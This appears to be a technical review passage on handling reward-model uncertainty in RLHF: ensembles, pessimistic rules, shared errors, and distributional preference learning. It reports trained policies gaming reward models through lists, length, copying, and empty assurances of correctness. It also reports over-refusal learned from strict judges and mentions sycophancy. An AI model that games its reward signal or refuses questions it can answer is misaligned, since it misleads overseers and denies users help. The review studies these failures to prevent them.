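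With best-of-n selection, all three rules beat the average result for a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. One of the three was the plain mean, which ignores disagreement, so some of the gain came from more accurate scores rather than from caution. Caution mattered when the labels were noisy, because the gold score of the answers chosen by the mean eventually fell as n grew, while the scores for the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

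Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a drift penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a drift penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be 20 times heavier to have the same effect, and performance fell significantly.

The researchers also found that, during PPO with noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20 per cent when it trained with a variance penalty of 0.1. Training on the mean therefore moved the policy towards answers on which the members disagreed, as one would expect if the policy was exploiting some of those members.

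In this design, the gold model's scores were correct by definition. The proxies could go wrong only because they were small, had limited data or were trained on flipped labels. The experiment therefore could not test what happens when the judges have a consistent bias, such as a liking for flattery, which every member of the ensemble would learn.

### One formula behind the three rules

Coste and colleagues had presented their rules as heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three from one formula. They start from a probability distribution $p$ over an answer's reward. For an ensemble of ten, $p$ gives each member's score a probability of one tenth. They then imagine an adversary who shifts probability towards the low scores, giving a new distribution $Q$, but pays a price for moving away from $p$:

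$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) \Big\}$$

The effective reward $\tilde r$ is the number that training should use in place of a single score. The constant $\beta$ sets the adversary's price. Hahami and colleagues give it the same value as the weight of the drift penalty, written $\tau$ in the RLHF objective above. (It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ of inverse reward design.)

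To find the minimum, let $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define a tilted distribution $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which gives low rewards extra weight. Taking logarithms gives $\log (Q^*/p) = -r/\beta - \log C$. Substituting this into the adversary's objective gives, for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) \;=\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) \;-\; \beta\log C$$

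The divergence on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q = Q^*$. The adversary therefore chooses $Q^*$, and the effective reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Each of the three rules follows from this formula:

- When $\beta$ is very large, $e^{-r/\beta}$ is close to $1 - r/\beta$, and the formula reduces to the mean. The adversary cannot afford to change anything.
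- When $\beta$ approaches zero, the lowest score dominates the average, and the formula approaches the minimum.
- When $p$ is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula equals $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. This is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/2\beta$.

For the ten members above, the exact formula and its Gaussian version give different results:

| $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Gaussian formula |
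|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 |

At $\beta = 1$ the adversary raises the combined weight of the two critics from 20 to 65 per cent. This lowers the average score to about −0.30, and adding the penalty for shifting the weights raises the result to 0.18. The Gaussian formula penalises disagreement too little here because it assumes the scores are spread symmetrically around the mean, whereas the two critics' scores lie much further from it than the other eight do.

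At $\beta = 0.1$ the adversary puts almost all the weight on the critics, for an average of −1, and the price of doing so adds back 0.16. The Gaussian formula gives −2.6, which is lower than any member's score. A bell curve has no lowest value, so the adversary can shift probability to rewards that no member proposed. In this example that happens whenever $\beta$ is below 0.2. (Hahami and colleagues estimate the variance by dividing by nine instead of ten, which makes the two Gaussian figures 0.24 and −2.96.)

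They still recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles. When $\beta$ is small, one low score can dominate the exact formula, and the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a handful of scores. Even a variance estimated from five scores has a typical error of about 71 per cent.

Hahami and colleagues also see an advantage in letting $\beta$ fix the size of the penalty, since developers then need not tune $\lambda$. This default looks doubtful with realistic numbers. Coste and colleagues' drift penalty of 0.01 would imply a $\lambda$ of 50, but they used a $\lambda$ of 0.1 in the PPO runs where they tracked disagreement. In the ten-member example, a $\lambda$ of 50 gives an effective reward of −31.4. Hahami and colleagues note that the adversary's constant and the drift penalty need not be equal, and that they equate them for simplicity. Their paper has no training runs to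 show which value works.

### Why the Bayesian version rewards uncertainty

The same paper derives another effective reward by a Bayesian route, and it has the opposite effect:

$$\tilde r = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

When the reward is known, the best policy under a drift penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. This looks like Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood that an answer is "optimal". If the reward is uncertain, Bayes' rule requires averaging that likelihood over $p$. The effective reward is the known reward that would produce the same policy.

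The exponential curve bends upwards, so possible high scores raise this average more than possible low scores reduce it. In the ten-member example at $\beta = 1$, the likelihood is 2.72 for eight members and 0.37 for two. The average is 2.25, which corresponds to an effective reward of 0.81, above the mean of 0.6. Suppose every member scores another answer at 0.6, and the two answers were equally likely before training. The Bayesian policy then gives the disputed answer about 1.2 times as often as the other one, and the pessimistic policy gives it about 0.65 times as often.

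As shown earlier, an agent maximising expected reward behaves as if it were certain of the average, so it would use 0.6, even with a drift penalty. The Bayesian version uses a higher value because it averages $e^{r/\beta}$ instead of $r$. Researchers adopted that likelihood because it reproduces the known best policy when the reward is certain, but there are other ways to extend it to uncertain rewards. The Bayesian treatment of the reward therefore does not make training cautious, and all the caution in this derivation comes from the adversary.

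A bonus for uncertainty can be useful while people are still labelling answers. *RewardUQ* lists several methods that seek out uncertain answers to learn from them. But if the reward models are frozen, nobody corrects their mistakes, and the bonus draws the policy towards the answers whose high scores are least reliable.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have used Coste and colleagues' variance rule as a baseline for their own methods, and it has not always done well. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained small open Pythia and Qwen models to summarise posts and follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers that a stronger judge model preferred to a human-written reference answer.

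| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Ensemble with variance penalty | Ono and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
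| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model in all four summary settings. On instructions, training against a single reward model made the policy worse than it was at the start. The ensemble prevented nearly all of that damage but hardly improved the policy. The ensemble's three members were each smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar, which put the ensemble at a disadvantage. However, larger members did not help in the Pythia 1B setting. Four of the ensemble's six results come from a single run.

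Ono and colleagues' own method estimates uncertainty from one reward model. The training algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes an answer more likely if its score is above the group's average, and less likely if it is below. The difference from the average is the answer's advantage, $A_j$. They ask how much the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to change before the advantage changed sign:

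$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

$h_j$ is the list of features that the last layer receives for answer $j$, and $\bar h$ is the group's average. An answer with unusual features and a score near the average has a small $\Delta_j$, so a slight error in the weights could reverse the update. The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, which shrinks the update more when $\Delta_j$ is smaller and reverses it when $\Delta_j$ is below $\epsilon$. It beat the single reward model in five of the six settings, but it still needed a drift penalty, since performance collapsed when the penalty was very small. The researchers also used the judge's verdicts to choose every method's settings, which developers could not do if the true reward were unknown.

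Fu and Xue compared Coste and colleagues' three rules with their own method, which trains a reward model with several specialised parts and then merges them into an ordinary one. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter policy with PPO and had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compare the answers. The best version of their method beat the minimum rule in 28.3 per cent of comparisons and lost in 11.5 per cent, and the rest were ties. It won 23.9 per cent and lost 13.7 per cent against the variance rule, and won 22.0 per cent and lost 17.6 per cent against the plain mean. The mean did best of the three rules against their method, so these indirect comparisons give no sign that penalising disagreement improved on simple averaging.

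The clearest benefit of using disagreement has been a lower risk of harm. Banerjee and colleagues left the reward at the ensemble's mean and scaled the drift penalty by the variance:

$$\sum_i \Big( \hat R_i - \sigma_i^2 \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)} \Big)$$

Under this rule the policy can move far from its starting behaviour $\pi_0$ on answers the members agree on, but must stay close to it on disputed ones. The researchers trained 80 policies with this objective and 80 with ordinary PPO, starting from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and using ten reward models. They judged the results with a larger reward model. With ordinary PPO, 29 per cent of policies ended up worse than the starting one, compared with 5 per cent under the new objective. The average reward did not change significantly, at 0.34 against 0.31, but a developer who trains only one policy would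 value the lower risk of making it worse.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) represent uncertainty within a single reward model. Their model computes a reward from hidden features and weights, and keeps a probability distribution over both, with priors that push most of them towards zero. They trained it on 40,000 comparisons, using a base model with 2 billion parameters. It correctly predicted 74.2 per cent of held-out preferences, compared with 69.9 per cent for an ensemble and 68.8 per cent for an ordinary reward model. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the figures were 83.6, 72.2 and 70.3 per cent. Its scores also depended less on length, with a correlation between length and reward of 0.12, against 0.49 for the ordinary model, on a test set in which the worse answers were deliberately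 longer.

There is less evidence about the resulting policies. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the policy trained with the Bayesian reward in 51 per cent of cases and the original model in 31 per cent. They did not compare it with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, so the result does not show how much the Bayesian method contributed. The gain in accuracy may also come more from the priors than from the uncertainty, because the priors discourage the reward model from relying on superficial features.

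Any penalty for uncertainty depends on the uncertainty estimates being right. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee this in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They train a reward model to output a range for each answer, then use held-out data to adjust the ranges until they contain the true reward at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. Answers with wide ranges have less influence on training. To show why this is needed, they describe a group of four answers to a request for a brief tip. A wordy, heavily formatted answer is mistakenly scored 20, which raises the group's average to 9. A good answer that scored 8 is now below average, so training makes it less likely.

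The guarantee holds only if new answers resemble the held-out ones, and policy training tends to produce answers that do not.

### What the members disagree about

These methods rest on the assumption that the expected error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. Singha (2026) states this assumption as a formula in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. Singha's method discounts rewards when value estimates or annotators disagree, and it reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in simulated tasks with artificial annotators. If the assumption is false, a reward can be badly wrong while the measured uncertainty is low, and no penalty applies.

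Whether the assumption is plausible depends on why the ensemble members disagree. Members of a typical ensemble share the same data, design and training objective, so their spread reflects how far a limited set of comparisons fails to determine the scores, which is how *RewardUQ* defines the uncertainty it measures. With enough comparisons, the members would converge on whatever best predicts the raters' choices and the penalty would disappear, even if those choices did not reflect what the designers wanted.

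If 60 per cent of comparisons favour a frank answer over a soothing one, as in the earlier example, every member of the ensemble would learn the same reward gap between them given enough data. The variance would be close to zero, and the ensemble would not represent the question of whether candour matters more than comfort. If OpenAI had trained five reward models on the thumbs-up data that made GPT-4o sycophantic, all five could have learned that users like agreement.

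An ensemble could represent rival values if each member were trained on judgements of a different value, such as candour or kindness. The developer would then have to assign credences to the members and put their scores on a common scale. Neither problem arises when the members differ only in their random seeds, because they are then interchangeable estimates of the same quantity.

Ensembles also do little to make a policy uncertain in the way that might lead it to accept correction. The mean, the minimum and the variance rule each combine the members' scores into one number per answer, and the policy trains on that number as if it were certain. The disagreement is represented only in the training software, so the finished policy has no credences over rewards that a person's instruction could change. This kind of uncertainty therefore gives it no reason to ask a question or to let someone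 switch it off.

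## Errors that every reward model in an ensemble shares

Suppose ten reward models all score a flattering answer 3 points too high. The mean and the minimum both rise by 3 and the variance stays the same, so all three rules for combining scores pass the whole error on to the policy. The general formula that Hahami and colleagues derived also passes on the whole error, at any level of pessimism.

A penalty on disagreement also changes which errors a policy exploits. It lowers the reward for answers that only a few members overrate, so the policy's best remaining way to get undeserved reward is to give answers that every member overrates.

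### Early evidence

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested how well disagreement among ensemble members predicts error. All the members started from the same pretrained language model and learned from people's comparisons of summaries. Each had its own randomly initialized final layer and trained on its own random half of the comparisons. The researchers used the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label, expecting labels to be most useful where members disagreed. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

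To measure ensembles' errors against known answers, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on the full dataset, treated its predictions as correct, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions. How much an ensemble's members disagreed about a comparison was only weakly related to the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model.

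In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues directly examined the effect of pretraining. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members had different pretraining seeds and one whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

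The reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on held-out data, but they often disagreed about answers that optimisation had selected. Two models with different pretraining picked different summaries from the same 16 more than half the time. A larger reward model scored the summary chosen by best-of-n selection higher than the unoptimised policy's summary in 85.3 per cent of cases when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90 per cent for one with varied pretraining. These ensembles used the plain mean of their members' scores, which usually did about as well as more cautious ways of combining them.

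Reinforcement learning moved the policies further from their starting point, and scores from the larger reward model sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most often with single reward models. In ensembles with varied pretraining, it happened only with the smallest reward models. A separate judge that was not trained on the same preference data detected more exploitation than the larger reward model did. An evaluator can therefore miss exploitation if it shares training data with the reward models it checks.

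Several exploits survived even with varied pretraining, because every member rewarded them:

- Policies trained for helpfulness wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data.
- Policies trained to summarise Reddit posts wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied much more of the post.
- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave them fewer facts to get wrong.

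The raters had shown no preference for lists and only a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### Separating shared error from member-specific error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain these results by splitting the error in two. For a given prompt, member $j$ gives answer $a$ the score

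$$r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + c(a) + u_j(a)$$

Here $q$ is the answer's true quality. The offset $b_j$ is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it does not affect which answer wins. The shared error $c$ is the same for every member, and the member-specific error $u_j$ is not. Suppose that these two errors are independent, that each averages zero over the possible answers, and that all $J$ members have the same offset. Then

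$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for an answer. Averaging reduces only the member-specific part, and disagreement measures only that part. Two ensembles of five show how misleading disagreement can be:

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
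|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared error | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Mostly member-specific error | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The members of the second ensemble disagree nine times as much as those of the first, but their average is far more accurate. A penalty on disagreement would therefore fall mainly on the more accurate ensemble.

The correlation between two members' errors, $\rho$, is the shared variance divided by the total. It determines how many independent members the ensemble is worth:

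$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho = 0.5$, five members count as $5/3$, or about 1.7, independent members. A hundred count as $100/50.5$, or just under 2, and an ensemble of any size can count as at most $1/\rho = 2$.

### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

One might hope that a cleverer statistic than the variance would detect shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can if it uses only the scores. Write $e_j = c + u_j$ for a member's whole error, and take any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the possible answers. Add it to quality and subtract it from every member's error:

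$$q'(a) = q(a) + h(a), \qquad e_j'(a) = e_j(a) - h(a)$$

Every score stays the same, because

$$q' + b_j + e_j' = (q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = r_j$$

The differences between members also stay the same, since $h$ cancels. But the shared error has changed by $-h$, and $h$ could be almost anything. Two situations with different shared errors can therefore produce identical scores, so no calculation on the scores can tell them apart.

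Suppose all five members of an ensemble score a flattering answer 8 and a frank answer 6. Those scores may be correct. It may also be that the flattering answer is worth 6 and the frank one 8, and every member scores the first 2 points too high and the second 2 points too low. Adding a hundred members with the same bias would not help distinguish the two cases. That requires outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

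### How far a search can exploit the error

Suppose a developer draws $K$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Let $z_k$ be the error of the mean on answer $k$, leaving out the offset. Afrin and Shihab assume that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance $v$, or formally that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda z_k}] \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$ for every $\lambda$. The chosen answer's error cannot exceed the largest of the $K$ errors, and for any positive $\lambda$,

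$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k z_k\Big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. On average, the search therefore overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most this amount plus any offset. The chosen answer can also be worse than the best of the $K$, by at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$ in expectation.

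If $\rho = 0.5$ and each member has a total error variance of 1, the bound with 32 candidates is 2.6 for a single reward model, 2.0 for an ensemble of five and 1.9 for an ensemble of a hundred. Expanding the ensemble from five members to a hundred lowers the bound only as much as cutting the candidates from 32 to about 18. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, and doubling its value at 32 candidates takes about a million.

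These figures are upper limits, and they depend on the assumption about large errors. The result extends to an adaptive search only if the errors remain equally well behaved given everything the search has already tried. Policy training can violate that condition by moving towards answers on which the reward models are less reliable.

### Audits on real models

Afrin and Shihab measured shared error in a panel of four reward models from three model families, using a separate reward model to judge quality. The four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent reward models. With 32 candidate answers per prompt, using four reward models instead of one reduced the overestimate of the chosen answer's quality by 33 per cent for one small language model and 46 per cent for another. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best candidate shrank by only 10 and 16 per cent, respectively.

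The effective number of 1.5 is uncertain because the standard was itself a reward model. Independent noise in the standard would make the number too low, since Afrin and Shihab show that such noise looks exactly like shared error. Any mistakes the standard shared with the panel would make it too high.

A second audit avoided this problem by using school mathematics questions with known answers. Five reward models chose among 32 attempts at each of 120 questions. Averaging their scores picked a correct attempt on 10.0 per cent of questions, although about 37 per cent had at least one correct attempt. Taking the minimum score, penalising disagreement and weighting the models based on the covariance of their errors each reached 10.8 per cent, or one more question out of 120. The five together beat single reward models by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The language model that produced the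 attempts was very weak, so the audit could have missed modest differences between these ways of combining scores.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found similar dependence among language models acting as judges. Nine models from seven developers classified the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and the majority label from 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent.

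If reward models share a doubt about one kind of correct answer, a policy trained on them can learn to almost never give it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), Yue and Vance trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with other language models judging the answers. The trained models learned to abstain only when the judges were strict, but strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. In one case, a judge rejected eleven of the twelve such answers given during training, and the trained model then refused to name 98 per cent of the former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right answer 94 per cent of the time, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

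Taking a majority vote of five judges did not help. One trained model refused 85 per cent of the questions about former capitals whose answers it had known, and another refused 95 per cent. The problem was not visible in the overall accuracy and refusal rates, because an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random would have produced similar figures.

### When every value hypothesis omits the same thing

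The proof about scores also applies to hypotheses about which values are correct. If every hypothesis omits the same consideration, their agreement is not evidence about that consideration, and the system will be overconfident in cases where it matters.

Suppose the assistant from the earlier example, which is unsure whether a user wants candour or encouragement about a business plan, could improve the plan by hiding a fee from customers. Both of its hypotheses concern only what the user wants, so both might score this at +8, and pessimism would have no effect. Asking the user which they prefer would not help, because the assistant would hide the fee whatever the reply. More evidence would not help either, because Bayes' rule only moves credence among the hypotheses the assistant already has. This limitation also matters for whether an uncertain agent accepts being shut down.

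The reward models in an ensemble can share a bias in their values that nobody chose. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten leading open reward models scored every possible single-token answer (a word or word fragment) to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Reward models built on Meta's Llama language models gave relatively high scores to words about individual freedom and achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about love and relationships.

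The difference remained when the researchers trained reward models on both bases with the same comparisons and settings. Reducing the difference substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from the other two. An ensemble of Llama-based reward models that differed only in their random seeds would probably share the Llama slant, so a penalty on disagreement would not remove it.

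### Checking against something outside the ensemble

The best-supported remedy is to base the reward partly on ground truth. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics. They asked an evaluator model whether each answer was correct and used its probability of "yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept increasing, because the language model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the language model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

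The researchers then showed the evaluator the correct answer for a small share of the problems. With 10 per cent, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training, and with 1 per cent it declined only slightly. The reward was the logarithm of the probability of "yes", so a confident "no" gave a very low reward, which may help explain why so few correct answers were enough.

In Yue and Vance's experiments, models trained with graders that knew the answers lost at most 2 per cent of the former capitals. But an outside check can introduce new errors. On another set of questions, grading against the answer key marked more than a third of correct answers wrong because their wording did not match. In four of six runs with one model, the model trained on this key ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.

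There is no answer key for values, so a check on the ensemble has to come from people or other models whose errors are unrelated to the ensemble's. Raters who enjoy flattery, for example, cannot check an ensemble that rewards it. Afrin and Shihab show that two imperfect standards are enough to measure shared error if their mistakes are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. When they compared two reward models as possible standards, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. So at least one of the models was a poor guide to quality on open-ended prompts, where an outside standard is most needed.

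### Using more varied hypotheses

Eisenstein and colleagues got a limited improvement from varying pretraining. Choosing models from different developers is a less reliable way to get variety. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each developer, the effective number of independent judges fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs contained models from different developers. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models, so adding people may provide more variety than adding models.

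Reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ in how they value freedom and love, and a developer could combine them to make that disagreement visible. But combining them could not reveal a value that both underrate. Someone has to think of the missing consideration and write or train a hypothesis that includes it.

### Limiting optimisation

Limiting optimisation can reduce the damage from a shared error that nobody has identified, but it also restricts genuine improvement. Under Afrin and Shihab's bound, to halve the possible overstatement from a search over 32 candidates, a developer would have to cut the search to two or three.

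Stopping training early could have avoided the collapse in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, but choosing when to stop required measuring accuracy against known answers. A drift penalty doesn't require known answers, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that it complements an ensemble. The penalty does not protect against errors that a policy can learn while staying close to its starting behaviour. Yue and Vance used a drift penalty in all their main runs, but their models still learned to refuse questions they could answer.

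## Reward models that record disagreement between people

Adding annotators brings in different values as well as different errors. A reward model learns from the prompt, the answers and which answer somebody chose, but not from who chose it or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity and the instructions they were following. When annotators hold different values, training still has to fit one score to each answer, which amounts to holding a vote among them.

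### The voting rule inside a reward model

The Borda score of an answer $y$, named after the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen rival $z$:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores if it has unlimited data and can give each answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, changing any one reward slightly does not improve the training loss, which requires

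$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = B(y)$$

The left-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The table gives the percentage of people who prefer each answer to each of the others.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Borda score |
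|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

B gets the highest reward even though most people prefer A. That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But without C among the candidates, A would beat B by 60 to 40, so the result depends on which answers the developer sampled. A's supporters could also make A win by falsely ranking B last, which would cut B's score to 40. Many developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote. A then comes first, and the minority has no influence.

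Comparisons also lose most of the information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families. Its users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the answers have these values:

| | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average |
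|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the grant | −1 | +20 | 3.2 |
| Leave it out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone chooses the answer they prefer, 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving the grant out, and the reward model scores that answer about 1.4 higher. The gap would be the same if the information were worth +2,000 to the low-income students rather than +20. Noisy choices help a little, because people with weak preferences sometimes choose the other answer. If each student chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving the grant out would win only 58 per cent of comparisons. The reward model would still score that answer higher, and raising +20 to +2,000 would have almost no effect, because the low-income students already choose the answer that mentions the grant nearly every time.

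Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the resulting loss as the best achievable average utility divided by the average the trained policy delivers, with each person's utilities between 0 and 1. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a worst-case ratio of at least about $\beta/2$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no rival policy would beat more than half the time, achieves this limit. The worst-case ratio for RLHF is at least about twice as large, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the policy must stay close to a reference model.

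### Learning a spread for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of rewards. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and fits them to the comparisons with

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Another version assigns probabilities to a set of fixed reward levels. The spread represents how far an answer's value varies with the hidden context, so unlike the spread of an ordinary ensemble it can remain even with unlimited data.

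A developer can then score each answer at a low quantile of its distribution, such as the 0.01 quantile, which only 1 per cent of the distribution falls below. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, this score equals $\mu - 2.33s$, so it is similar to the variance penalties used with ensembles.

The researchers tested this in 2023 on a dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had labelled half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the reward models had no information about which was which. They then took "jailbreak" prompts, which trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

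| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Mean and variance | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Mean and variance, 0.01 quantile | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Fixed levels | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Fixed levels, 0.01 quantile | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Both versions that learned a distribution did worse than the ordinary model until the researchers used the low quantile. The better version then cut the rate from 25.1 to 13.4 per cent and lost two points of accuracy. The researchers tested only the reward models' scores and did not train a chatbot on them. The disagreement was also unusually clear-cut, because it came from two sets of instructions that conflict on exactly these prompts.

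### Matching a population's split

Later researchers asked whether such spreads correspond to real disagreement. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the formula above unchanged. Doubling keeps the quantiles in the same order but changes their size relative to a drift penalty. Fang and colleagues therefore add labels that record whether an answer clears each of two quality thresholds, one low and one high. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84 per cent chance of clearing the first and a 50 per cent chance of clearing the second, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 2.

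One study trained reward models on comparisons that had split human annotators. On one of these datasets, a version with threshold labels scored 80.4 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 71.7 for an ordinary model and 73.2 for a mean-and-variance model without the labels. On a second test, it scored 58.2 against the ordinary model's 59.3. Selecting answers by lower quantiles improved their quality, as judged by a larger reward model. During PPO training, the mean-and-variance model without threshold labels soon led to reward hacking, while the versions with the labels remained stable. But the labels came from AI judges or another reward model, so some of the benefit may come from those models' ability to judge quality rather than from a better record of human disagreement.

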